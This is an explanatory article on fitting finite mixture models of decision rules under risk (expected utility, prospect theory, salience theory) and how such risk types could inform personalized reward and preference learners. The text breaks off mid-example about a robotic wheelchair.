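# Using risk types from econometrics to build personalized reward and preference learners

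## Background: rewards, risky choices and decision rules

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices, comparisons or demonstrations. It produces a reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person seems to want it, and engineers use such functions to fit robots and language models to their users. Economists studying a similar problem offer people gambles and use their choices to infer both what each person values and how that person deals with risk. Some people weigh every outcome by its true probability. Others give rare events more weight than the odds justify, or mind losing $50 more than they enjoy winning it. To allow for both kinds of people, economists can fit a finite mixture model, which sorts people into a few classes that are not directly observed. Few preference learners do this, and even those that allow for several kinds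 of user mostly vary what the users want while assuming that they all handle risk alike.

### One choice with two explanations

Ruth can take $100 for certain or a lottery ticket that has a 71% chance of paying $200 and otherwise pays nothing. She takes the $100, although the ticket pays $142 on average.

Perhaps Ruth values the second hundred dollars much less than the first. Or perhaps she values the two almost equally but treats a 71% chance as if it were little better than 50%. Someone who sees only this choice cannot tell which explanation is right, although the two lead to very different forecasts of what she will do with the next ticket.

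### Expected utility

Expected utility is the rule behind the first explanation. It values a gamble A by adding up the utility of each outcome times its true probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o) · U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o) is the probability of each one if the person chooses A, and U(o) is a number for how much the person prefers it. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella now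 has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which choice has the higher expected utility.

Philosophers mostly defend expected utility as an account of how people should choose. Even if they are right, it may not describe how people actually choose, which is what a preference learner needs to model.

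A common utility function for money is the power function U(x) = x^a. With a = 1, the person cares only about the average payout, and the ticket is worth $142. With a smaller exponent, each additional dollar adds less utility, so the person is risk averse. If Ruth follows expected utility with a = 0.49, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.71 × 200^0.49 = 9.52 and the sure $100 has a utility of 100^0.49 = 9.55, so she narrowly prefers the sure $100.

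### Prospect theory

The second explanation comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) introduced the version that most researchers now use. Prospect theory differs from expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as the money they have now, instead of valuing their final wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the probability.

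The value function has one branch for gains and one for losses:

v(x) = x^a if x is zero or more
v(x) = −λ · (−x)^b if x is below zero

The exponents a and b make the hundredth dollar matter less than the first, in either direction. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion: with λ = 2, losing $50 hurts twice as much as winning $50 pleases (if a and b are equal). The weighting function is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1−p)^g)^(1/g)

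The weighting function returns the true probability when g = 1, but when g is below 1 it raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters separately for each of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for g with gains and 0.69 for g with losses. At g = 0.61, a 5% chance has a weight of about 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79.

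Suppose Paul follows prospect theory with those median values and is offered the ticket that Ruth turned down. The weight of a 71% chance is 0.54, and v(200) is 105.9, so the ticket is worth 0.54 × 105.9, or about 57.2. The sure $100 is worth 57.5, so Paul, like Ruth, narrowly prefers the sure money.

The two kinds of person value a ticket with a 5% chance of $200 differently. The table shows the sure amount that each kind finds just as good as each ticket.

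| Decision rule | 5% chance of $200 | 71% chance of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, a = 1 | $10.00 | $142 |
| Expected utility, a = 0.88 | $6.65 | $136 |
| Expected utility, a = 0.49 (Ruth) | $0.44 | $99 |
| Prospect theory, a = 0.88, g = 0.61 (Paul) | $20 | $99 |

Ruth would sell the second ticket, the long shot, for half a dollar, while Paul would want twice its average payout. A learner that had data only from the first choice, and modeled Paul as having the same preferences as Ruth, would underestimate his selling price for the second ticket by a factor of more than forty.

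When a gamble has more than two outcomes, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better). Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die roll in which the player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. The $6 prize has the weight w(1/6), the $4 prize w(1/3) − w(1/6), and the $2 prize w(1/2) − w(1/3). At g = 0.61 these weights are 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, although each prize has the same one-in-six chance. The weighting function therefore gives extreme outcomes more weight than middling ones. The cumulative form also fixes a flaw in the 1979 theory, which could rank a gamble above another that was better in every respect.

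Together the two functions produce what the paper calls the fourfold pattern. People take risks for unlikely gains and avoid risks when gains are likely. With losses they do the reverse, paying to remove a small chance of a loss and gambling to avoid a probable one. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

Twenty-five students are too few to establish a constant. Later work has confirmed the general shape but made the exact values less certain. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers. The mean sensitivity to probability is 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. The mean curvature for gains corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, which gives a much more curved function than 0.88 does. The estimates vary widely between studies, and the recorded study features explain only about a fifth of the variation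 in probability sensitivity. The weighting formula above is the most common, used for roughly a third of the estimates. Most of the rest use two-parameter curves or the curves of the economist Drazen Prelec.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean loss-aversion coefficient λ of 1.955 across 607 estimates. However, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that around half are loss tolerant, with a λ below 1. In their study, 60% of the general public accepted a coin flip that wins $10 or loses $12, compared with 28% of students. A learner that uses a λ estimated from students would therefore wrongly treat about half of its users as loss averse.

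### How a preference learner works

A preference learner does not see utilities. It sees choices, and it needs a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in value between two options into a probability of choosing one of them:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V(A) − V(B))))

V is the value of an option to the person. The parameter β is the choice sensitivity, which sets how reliably the person picks the higher-value option. If A is better by one unit, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. As β approaches zero, the probability of picking A approaches 50%.

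Learners usually fit the reward function by maximum likelihood. The learner starts with a guess at the reward function, uses the formula to compute the probability of each choice the person made, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. It then adjusts the reward function to maximize this sum. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features (such as a robot's speed and its distance from pedestrians), this procedure amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two options. They also note that only differences in reward affect the choice probabilities, so no amount of data would reveal a ten-point increase in the reward for every outcome.

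Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known application. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people have written. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They penalize the language model for moving too far from the first-stage model, because otherwise it would learn to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

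In that pipeline the annotators compare finished texts, so V(A) is the reward of text A. When an option can turn out in several ways, developers must decide how V combines the rewards of the possible outcomes. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that moves among pedestrians, where turning left might lead to a clear path or, occasionally, a collision. The paper keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and defines two versions of V. The first multiplies each reward by its probability and adds the results, as expected utility requires. The second passes the rewards through a value function and the probabilities through Prelec's weighting function, as in prospect theory. The paper notes that most existing learners use the first version for everybody.

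### Three ways in which people differ

Two users may make different choices because they want different things. For example, one may care strongly about avoiding a collision, while the other cares mostly about not arriving late. This difference in reward would lead them to choose differently even if every outcome were certain.

People may also follow different rules under risk, as Ruth and Paul do. A person's risk type is the class of rule they follow, not the parameter values within the rule. Ruth, with a = 0.49, and a friend with a = 0.88 are both expected-utility users. The friend would pay much more for either ticket, but the same formula describes both of them once the learner has found each person's exponent. Similarly, a loss-averse American with λ = 2 and a loss-tolerant one with λ = 0.7 can both follow prospect theory.

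Giving Ruth a more elaborate utility function would work for the two tickets in the table, since a curve with a suitable bend can pass through both of Paul's prices. It fails in general, as a pair of choices that Tversky and Kahneman take from Prelec shows. Most respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Under expected utility, with the utility of winning nothing set to zero, this means that $30,000 has less than twice the utility of $20,000. Most also preferred a gamble with a 1% chance of $30,000 and a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. Subtracting the 32% chance of $20,000 from both sides shows that $30,000 must have more than twice the utility of $20,000. If a person makes both choices without error, no utility function can explain them under expected utility. Prospect theory can, because it allows the step from 1% to 2% to weigh more than the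 step from 33% to 34%.

However, expected utility is a special case of prospect theory. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), who brought the theory into reinforcement learning in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, note that undistorted weights and values give the ordinary expectation. If g and λ are both 1, Paul becomes an expected-utility user who measures outcomes from his reference point. A learner could therefore skip the classes and estimate a g for each person. Whether the classes are useful depends on whether people cluster or spread out evenly along the scale. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) found two clusters, with roughly 80% of their subjects distorting probabilities and the rest weighing them almost linearly.

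The third difference is noise. People contradict themselves, and some do so more than others. When Tversky and Kahneman had the same students price the same gambles on different days, the correlation between the two sets of prices averaged only 0.55. In the Bradley-Terry formula, β accounts for this noise, but it is easily confused with the strength of a person's wants, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities the same. The learner therefore has to fix one of the two scales by convention. It also can't carry a β over from one rule to the other without considering the scale of the rewards. The sure $100 was worth 9.55 on Ruth's scale and 57.5 on Paul's, so a gap of one unit matters more for her. Noise can also vary with the kind of question, so *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) allows separate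 noise levels for gambles over gains, over losses and over both.

A decision rule is harder to separate from noise than the formulas imply. Imai and colleagues review theories in which imprecise perception of probabilities produces the same curve, without any preference for distorted odds. They cite an experiment by Oprea that found the same insensitivity to probability in tasks that were just as complicated but involved no risk. If these theories are right, w(p) still predicts what Paul will choose, but it may not describe what he wants.

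### Finite mixture models

A finite mixture model is a statistical model in which each person comes from one of a few unobserved classes, and each class has a share of the population. Some authors call it a latent-class model. For a person i and K classes,

P(choices of i) = π₁ · L₁(choices of i) + … + π_K · L_K(choices of i)

The shares π₁ to π_K add up to 1. Each L is the probability of the person's whole series of choices if the person belongs to that class. It is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual choices.

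The product is inside the sum because each person belongs to the same class for all of their choices. Suppose that 80% of people are like Paul and take the 5% ticket over a sure $10 nine times in ten. The other 20% care only about the average payout and, since the ticket pays $10 on average, take it half the time. A stranger then takes the ticket with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the same stranger gets the offer twice, the probability of taking the ticket both times is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. Treating the two choices as independent would give 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67. The difference reflects the correlation between one person's choices, which allows a statistician to recover the classes from the data.

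The formula does not specify how the classes differ. In most mixture models for preference learning, each class has its own reward function but all classes share the same V, so Ruth and Paul could differ only in how much they like money. In the economists' models, the classes can differ in V.

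## How economists sort people into risk types

To fit a mixture of decision rules, an economist starts with a set of gambles and a record of what each person chose. The economist does not know which rule each person follows or which parameter values belong to each rule. Either would be easy to estimate if the other were known, and a finite mixture model estimates both together.

### The procedure

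1. List the candidate rules, such as expected utility and prospect theory.
2. For each rule, write the probability of a single choice as a formula that contains the rule's parameters.
3. Multiply these probabilities over all of a person's choices.
4. Weight each rule's product by the share of people in that class, and add up the results.
5. Find the shares and parameters that make everyone's choices most probable.
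6. With those estimates, compute each person's posterior type probability, which is the probability, given the person's choices, that he or she belongs to a particular class.

Suppose that Nadia takes a ticket with a 5% chance of $200 instead of a sure $10. She then turns down a ticket with a 71% chance of $200 in favor of a sure $100. The economist considers two classes. Both have a utility exponent of 0.88 and a choice sensitivity of 0.3, but the prospect-theory class also distorts probabilities, with g = 0.61. The Bradley-Terry formula gives these probabilities:

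| Class | Takes the 5% ticket | Turns down the 71% ticket | Makes both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| Prospect theory | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.456 |

If 20% of people belong to the expected-utility class and 80% to the prospect-theory class, the probability of Nadia's two choices is 0.2 × 0.0017 + 0.8 × 0.456, or about 0.365. Nearly all of that comes from the prospect-theory term, so her posterior probability of following prospect theory is above 0.99. In general, for person i and class c,

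τ(i,c) = π(c) · L(c, choices of i) / Σ π(m) · L(m, choices of i)

where the sum runs over all the classes m. This is Bayes' rule, with the class shares as the prior.

Two choices are enough to classify Nadia here only because the example fixes the exponent at 0.88. Someone in an expected-utility class with Ruth's exponent of 0.49 would turn down the 71% ticket about half the time, so Nadia's second choice would hardly count as evidence against that class. The economist therefore has to estimate each class's parameters from the whole sample before trusting anyone's posterior.

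### The EM algorithm

That estimation is the hard part. The quantity to maximize is the sum, over people, of the logarithm of the mixture probability:

ln L = Σ over i of ln [ Σ over c of π(c) · L(c, choices of i) ]

The *Supplement to "Risk and Rationality"* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) describes two problems with maximizing the function directly. The function is so non-linear that a standard optimizer may be slow or fail to find a maximum. It also often has several local maxima, so an optimizer may stop at one that is not the highest.

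If the economist knew who belonged to which class, both problems would be easier. Each class's share would be the fraction of people in it, and the economist could fit each class's rule to its members. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm treats class membership as missing data and fills it in with probabilities. It starts with a guess at all the parameters and then repeats two steps.

In the E step, the algorithm uses the current parameters to compute every person's posterior type probabilities τ(i,c) by the formula above. In the M step, it uses those probabilities as weights to update the shares and the parameters:

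new π(c) = (1/N) · Σ over i of τ(i,c)

new θ and ξ = the values that maximize Σ over i and c of τ(i,c) · ln L(c, choices of i; θ(c), ξ(i))

N is the number of people, θ(c) contains the parameters of rule c, and ξ(i) describes how noisy person i's answers are. A person with a posterior probability of 0.9 for prospect theory counts nine times as much in fitting the prospect-theory class as in fitting the other class.

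In a toy example, Ana, Ben and Cleo each get the same offer ten times and take the ticket nine, seven and four times. Each of the two classes has one parameter, the rate at which its members take the ticket. The algorithm starts with equal shares and rates of 80% and 50%. The E step gives posteriors for the 80% class of 0.96 for Ana, 0.63 for Ben and 0.03 for Cleo. These add up to 1.62, so the M step raises that class's share from 0.50 to 1.62/3 = 0.54. Its new rate is the average of the three people's rates weighted by these posteriors, 0.81, and the other class's rate falls to 0.49. With the new values, Ben's posterior rises to 0.66 in the next E step. In real applications, the M step has no such simple formula for each class's curvature and probability weighting, so the computer must search for the best values numerically.

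The likelihood never falls from one round of EM to the next, but the algorithm climbs to the nearest maximum even if a higher one exists elsewhere. Bruhin and colleagues found that ordinary EM tended to get stuck this way on the data from their 2003 experiment in Zurich. They replaced it with a simulated annealing version, which in every round has some chance of abandoning its current path and restarting in a different region. This makes the highest maximum much easier to find but takes far more computation.

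EM also becomes very slow as it approaches a maximum, so the same authors stopped it early and passed its estimates to the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno algorithm, a fast general-purpose optimizer that maximizes the log likelihood directly. Because those estimates were already near a good maximum, the optimizer was less likely to end up at a worse one. The combined routine reached the same answer from different random starting points, which is good evidence, though not proof, that it had found the highest maximum.

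Both refinements can be applied to choices other than gambles. Machine-learning researchers also use EM to fit mixtures of reward models to language-model users.

### Risk types in Zurich and Beijing

The study behind that supplement covered 448 people, with 179 in Zurich in 2003, 118 in Zurich in 2006 and 151 in Beijing in 2005. For each gamble, the researchers elicited a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person found just as good, instead of asking people to choose between pairs of gambles. They collected 17,800 of these amounts, about 40 per person. Because the data are amounts, the likelihood in step 2 is a bell curve around the amount that the rule predicts, not a Bradley-Terry probability.

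Bruhin and colleagues found the 80–20 split described in the previous section in all three data sets. The 20% who weighed probabilities almost linearly also valued money almost linearly, so they cared almost only about the average payout. Nearly everyone had a posterior probability close to one for a single class. A mixture model always returns shares, even if most people fall between the classes, but in that case many posteriors would have been near one half.

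The supplement also reports a model with three classes, fitted separately to the 246 men and the 202 women. It uses a weighting function with two parameters,

w(p) = δ · p^γ / (δ · p^γ + (1−p)^γ)

Lower values of γ make the curve flatter, so the person distinguishes less between likely and unlikely events. Higher values of δ raise the whole curve, which makes the person more optimistic about gains. The table gives the estimates for gains, and its last two columns apply the formula to a 5% and a 95% chance.

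| Class | Share | Utility exponent | γ | δ | Weight of 5% | Weight of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, expected utility | 18% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Men, prospect theory I | 33% | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Men, prospect theory II | 49% | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Women, expected utility | 24% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Women, prospect theory I | 37% | 0.97 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
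| Women, prospect theory II | 39% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The classes have nearly the same utility exponents and differ almost entirely in how they treat probabilities, so a mixture model in which people differed only in how much they valued money would miss nearly all of this variation.

The evidence for splitting prospect-theory types into two classes is weaker than the evidence for separating them from expected-utility types. Among men, the two prospect-theory classes differ mainly in γ, by about 0.25, and each estimate has a standard error above 0.1. Among women, they differ mainly in δ, where the standard errors exceed 0.2. The women in the expected-utility class also fit that label only loosely, because their γ of 0.78 is more than two standard errors below 1, which means they distort probabilities somewhat. In the supplement's regressions, women's γ for gains is also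 lower than men's in each of the three data sets, by 0.11 to 0.19.

The men's model has 512 parameters, but only 20 describe the classes: six for each class's risk preferences and two for the class shares. The other 492 are noise levels, one for gains and one for losses for each man. A preference learner that copied this design could take the classes from earlier users but would still have to estimate how noisy each new user's choices are.

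The design cannot measure loss aversion. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) point out in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that none of the gambles combined a possible gain with a possible loss. Estimating the loss-aversion multiplier λ requires such gambles, so Bruhin and colleagues had to fix it at 1 for everybody.

### Mixing over choices instead of people

Harrison and Rutström (2008), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, did include mixed gambles. They recruited 158 people at the University of Central Florida and gave each 60 pairs of lotteries, which produced 9,311 choices after they dropped the few cases of indifference. Some people saw only gains, with prizes from $0 to $15. Others received $15 at the start and saw the same prizes as losses of up to $15. A third group received $8 and faced the mixed gambles, in which they could win or lose up to $8.

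With these starting payments, the two rules can differ in their reference points as well as their weights. The expected-utility formula adds the payment to the prize, so losing $5 of a $15 payment is the same as winning $10. The prospect-theory formula counts the same outcome as a $5 loss.

The researchers first fitted prospect theory to everyone and then fitted a mixture of both rules. The estimated share for expected utility was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.69. The prospect-theory parameters changed a good deal:

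| Parameter | Prospect theory for everyone | Prospect theory within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for gains | 0.710 | 0.614 |
| Exponent for losses | 0.723 | 0.312 |
| Loss aversion λ | 1.380 | 5.781 |
| Weighting parameter | 0.911 | 0.681 |

When prospect theory has to account for every choice, including those that expected utility explains well, its parameters move toward expected utility. The smallest probability in the experiment, 13%, gets a weight of 0.15 when the weighting parameter is 0.911 and 0.20 when it is 0.681. In the single-rule model, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that people weighed probabilities correctly.

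Loss aversion rises less than λ does, because the exponent for losses fell at the same time and partly offsets the increase in λ. Losing $10 hurts about 1.4 times as much as winning $10 pleases under the single-rule estimates, and about 2.9 times as much under the mixture estimates. The ratio therefore roughly doubles, while λ more than quadruples. The estimate of λ is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 9.0. For these reasons, anyone who reuses these numbers should take all the parameters of a class together.

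An expected-utility share of 0.55 seems to contradict the 20% that Bruhin and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. The Zurich and Beijing share refers to people. Harrison and Rutström's share refers to choices. Their log likelihood is

ln L = Σ over all choices of ln [ π · P(choice under expected utility) + (1−π) · P(choice under prospect theory) ]

The sum over rules now applies to each choice separately, before the choices are combined. It is as if every person tossed a biased coin before each decision to pick a rule, whereas in a mixture over people, each person tosses the coin only once.

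Harrison and Rutström chose this form so that the same person could follow expected utility in some choices and not in others. They cite earlier evidence that expected utility works better for some kinds of gamble than for others. They also wanted to allow for people who apply two criteria to the same decision. They considered assigning each person to the single rule that fit best, but rejected the idea because it assumes that the task doesn't affect which rule a person follows.

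A preference learner can use a mixture over choices to predict how often a population will accept an offer, but not to accumulate evidence about one person. Even after thirty choices that all point to expected utility, the prior for the thirty-first is still 0.55. A mixture over people lets the learner accumulate that evidence, but only by assuming that a person's type stays the same from one choice to the next. If people switch rules according to the task, the learner will confidently assign them a type that doesn't fit their choices in the next task.

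The same study shows how to set a prior before a person has made any choices. In a second model, Harrison and Rutström let the expected-utility share depend on sex, age and other characteristics. The predicted probabilities of expected utility averaged 0.51 and were higher for men than for women. Many subjects were clearly in the expected-utility group, while most of the rest were only probably in the prospect-theory group. These probabilities are not posteriors, because they aren't updated on each person's own choices. Two women of the same age and background get the same probability even if they choose differently.

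A mixture model can also lead to a different conclusion than a test of which single theory fits best. When one rule has to explain all the choices, a standard test overwhelmingly favors prospect theory, but in the mixture, expected utility has the slightly larger share. The same test favors the mixture over prospect theory alone by only a small and statistically insignificant margin. The data are therefore compatible with two rules but do not firmly exclude a single rule.

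#### The field experiments

*Choice Under Uncertainty in Developing Countries* (Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor, 2005) applied the same method to 531 people in poor communities in Ethiopia, India and Uganda. Each person made eight choices between lotteries with only gains, in sums that were large relative to local incomes. The estimated share of expected utility was 0.46 overall, 0.35 in India, 0.51 in Uganda and 0.57 in Ethiopia.

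When the researchers fitted each rule alone, both implied that each additional dollar is worth less than the last, with utility exponents of about 0.46 for expected utility and 0.54 for prospect theory. In the mixture, the exponent for expected utility fell to about 0.2 and the exponent for prospect theory rose to about 1.2, so the prospect-theory part of the sample seemed to value each additional dollar more than the last. It also underweighted the experiment's probabilities, which ranged from 25% to 75%. This is not the usual pattern in Western laboratories, and the researchers suggest that drought or distrust of the experimenters may have made people pessimistic.

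Harrison and colleagues also object to their own result because the mixture allows only one exponent for everyone who follows expected utility. If most of those people are risk averse, the model has to put anyone who enjoys risk in the prospect-theory class, even if that person weighs probabilities correctly. The class would then contain people with unusual parameters instead of people with a different rule. A preference learner can have the same problem whenever it gives a class a single set of parameters. Letting the parameters vary within each class makes this less likely, but it requires more than these eight choices from each person.

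### The menu of rules

The shares depend on which rules the economist lists in step 1. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in a later paper also called *Risk and Rationality*, added a third candidate called salience theory. According to this theory, people pay most attention to the circumstances in which the two options pay very different amounts. A person buys a lottery ticket because the contrast between winning the jackpot and having no ticket stands out. The weight of a state of the world s is

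ω(s) = P(s) · d^r(s) / Σ P(m) · d^r(m)

where r(s) is the state's rank, with 1 for the most striking contrast, and the sum runs over all the states m. With d = 1 the weights equal the true probabilities. Smaller values of d shift weight toward the striking states.

The researchers separated the three theories with the following choice, which they took from Kahneman and Tversky:

- X pays 2,500 with a 33% chance, z with a 66% chance and nothing with a 1% chance.
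- Y pays 2,400 with a 34% chance and z with a 66% chance.

Most people choose Y when z is 2,400, which makes Y a sure thing, but choose X when z is 0. As with the similar pair in the previous section, expected utility does not allow this switch but prospect theory does.

Salience theory allows the switch only if separate draws determine what X and Y pay. With z = 0, X may then pay 2,500 while Y pays nothing, and this contrast attracts people to X. If a single draw determines both payoffs, X pays z exactly when Y does, so z creates no contrast and changing it should not change the choice.

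At the University of Lausanne, 283 people each made 84 or 93 such choices, covering both versions. They switched in the predicted direction in 28.3% of the possible cases with separate draws and in 16.9% with a single draw. Prospect theory cannot explain why the two rates differ, and salience theory cannot explain why people still switched with a single draw. A mixture model, in which different people follow different theories, can explain both. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto ran EM from a large grid of starting values and estimated that 38% of people followed prospect theory, 34% salience theory and 28% expected utility. Most people's posterior probabilities of belonging to each type were close to zero or one, and every model with only two of the three types fit worse.

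When the researchers left salience theory out of the model, the estimated type shares and parameters were still in line with those of earlier studies. One couldn't tell from such a result that a third rule was missing. Some of the people whom earlier studies assigned to prospect theory may therefore follow a different rule.

Salience types are harder for a preference learner to represent than prospect-theory types because, under salience theory, an option's value depends on the alternative it is compared with. A learner that stores one number V(A) for each option can represent a prospect-theory type, for whom that value stays the same whatever the alternative, but it cannot represent a salience type.

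The expected-utility group in Lausanne was also the noisiest. The model correctly predicted 64% of its choices, compared with 76% for the prospect-theory group and 83% for the salience-theory group. Assuming that people always pick the lottery with the higher average payout would have predicted 61%. Some members of the expected-utility group may weigh probabilities correctly but choose carelessly. Others may follow none of the three theories and be placed in this group because its low choice sensitivity allows for almost any pattern of answers.

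The researchers then tested the types on choices they had not used to fit them. People often choose a safer lottery over a riskier one but state a higher price for the riskier one when they see each lottery alone. Salience theory predicts these reversals, while under the other two theories they are noise. The net rate of reversals (those in the expected direction minus those in the opposite direction) was 43% for salience types, 33% for expected-utility types and 26% for prospect-theory types. The model predicted the differences between the groups well, but three groups are too few for a severe test. It also underestimated the rate in every group by about 27 percentage points.

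Parameters estimated separately for each person within a type predicted the reversals worse than the type's own parameters, explaining 2.5% of the variation between people compared with 5.4%. Even with more than 80 choices per person, the individual estimates apparently captured more noise than preference. A personalized system may therefore do better at first with the parameters of a user's type than with parameters fitted to that user alone.

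Harrison and Swarthout cast doubt on prospect theory. They gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students at Georgia State University 100 choices each, with gains, losses and mixtures of both. Net prizes went up to $70 for the undergraduates and $750 for the MBA students. The models they compared included rank-dependent utility, which distorts probabilities cumulatively, as prospect theory does, but has no reference point or loss aversion. A person who follows it treats a $20 loss out of a $70 payment as a gain of $50.

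Each person made enough choices for the researchers to fit every rule to them separately and use statistical tests to select one. Around 60% followed rank-dependent utility and just over 25% expected utility. The tests rarely favored prospect theory by a significant margin. The procedure gave expected utility an advantage, since a person stayed in that class unless the tests clearly rejected it. However, mixtures over choices gave similar results. Rank-dependent utility accounted for 66% of choices in a mixture with prospect theory, and expected utility accounted for 68% in a separate mixture with prospect theory.

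These results conflict less with the earlier ones than the labels imply. Bruhin and colleagues had set λ to 1 and called anyone who distorted probabilities a prospect-theory type. Harrison and Swarthout's definitions treat probability distortion alone as evidence for rank-dependent utility. Both studies find that most people distort probabilities and that between a fifth and just over a quarter do not. They differ on whether people also treat losses specially, which the older study could not measure.

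The answer may depend on whose money is at stake. Support for prospect theory was stronger when people could lose money they had earned than when they could lose money the experimenters had given them. Harrison and Swarthout still conclude in their published version (2023) that prospect theory needs to explain the data much better than it does. A safe course for a preference learner is to include both rules and ask some questions in which users could lose money that feels like their own.

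Harrison and Swarthout also criticize the standard parameter values that the previous section used for Paul, because each is a median taken separately. The student with the median λ may have had any values of the other parameters, so the sample may have included nobody like Paul. The parameters of a mixture class avoid this problem because the economist fits them jointly to the same choices.

Even the cumulative weights are in dispute. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* examined whether a prize's weight changes with its rank among the possible prizes. The standard version of prospect theory, fitted to the same people, implied changes of 20% to 40%, but the estimated changes were between −3% and +3%, and none differed reliably from zero. Other economists have challenged this work, but if it is right, rank-dependent utility is wrong for the same reason, and the menu should include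 a rule that distorts each probability without regard to rank.

### Classifying one person

Once an economist has estimated the classes, classifying a new person takes only step 6, which is easiest to follow in odds. After n choices, the odds that the person follows expected utility are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each choice. That ratio is the probability of the choice under expected utility divided by its probability under the alternative.

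Suppose a new person has a 0.2 prior probability of being an expected-utility type, which is about that type's share in Zurich and Beijing. The prior odds are then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that the person's choices favor expected utility by an average ratio of 1.2 each (a geometric average, because the ratios multiply).

- After 3 choices the odds are 0.25 × 1.2³ = 0.43, and the posterior probability is about 0.30.
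- After 8 choices the odds are 1.07, and the posterior is about 0.52.
- After 30 choices the odds are 59, and the posterior is about 0.98.

After three choices, the learner should still classify the person as a prospect theory type, even though all the evidence so far favors the other type. After eight choices, the number in the African and Indian field experiments, the two types would be about equally likely. The near-certain assignments in Zurich, Beijing and Lausanne depended on dozens of answers from each person.

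A posterior of 0.98 means that expected utility explains the choices far better than the alternative does, though it may still explain them poorly. If the person follows salience theory and the candidate rules don't include it, the posterior will often still approach one for whichever candidate fits better. The calculation also treats the class parameters as known, so errors in those parameters make it overconfident.

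An average ratio of 1.2 requires fairly good questions. Suppose expected utility gives an 80% chance that the person will take option A, while prospect theory gives 50%. Someone who follows expected utility will take A about eight times in ten. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favor of expected utility by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each choice of B multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the average ratio over ten such questions is about 1.2. If expected utility instead gives a 60% chance, the average ratio is only about 1.02, and reaching a posterior of 0.98 would take around 270 questions instead of 30. Few users would answer that many, so some researchers choose each question based on the previous answers.

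## Deciding whether one risk model is enough: the errors it causes

Thirty good questions may be too many for someone who only wants a robot to take them across a hospital, so a developer might reasonably skip them and assume one decision rule for every user. The harm from this assumption depends on the rule, the risks users faced when the learner collected their choices, and the risks the robot will encounter later.

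### Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben each ride in a robotic wheelchair. It can push through a crowded corridor, with some risk of a minor collision, or wait until the way is clear. Ann follows expected utility and rates a collision as 3.97 times as bad as a minute's delay. Ben rates a collision as exactly as bad as a minute's delay, but he weights probabilities with g = 0.69, Tversky and Kahneman's median for losses. If neither of them has a curved value function, the longest delay that each accepts to avoid a collision risk p is

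Ann: 3.97 · p minutes
Ben: 1 · w(p) minutes

Loss aversion plays no part here, because the delay and the collision are both losses and λ cancels out.

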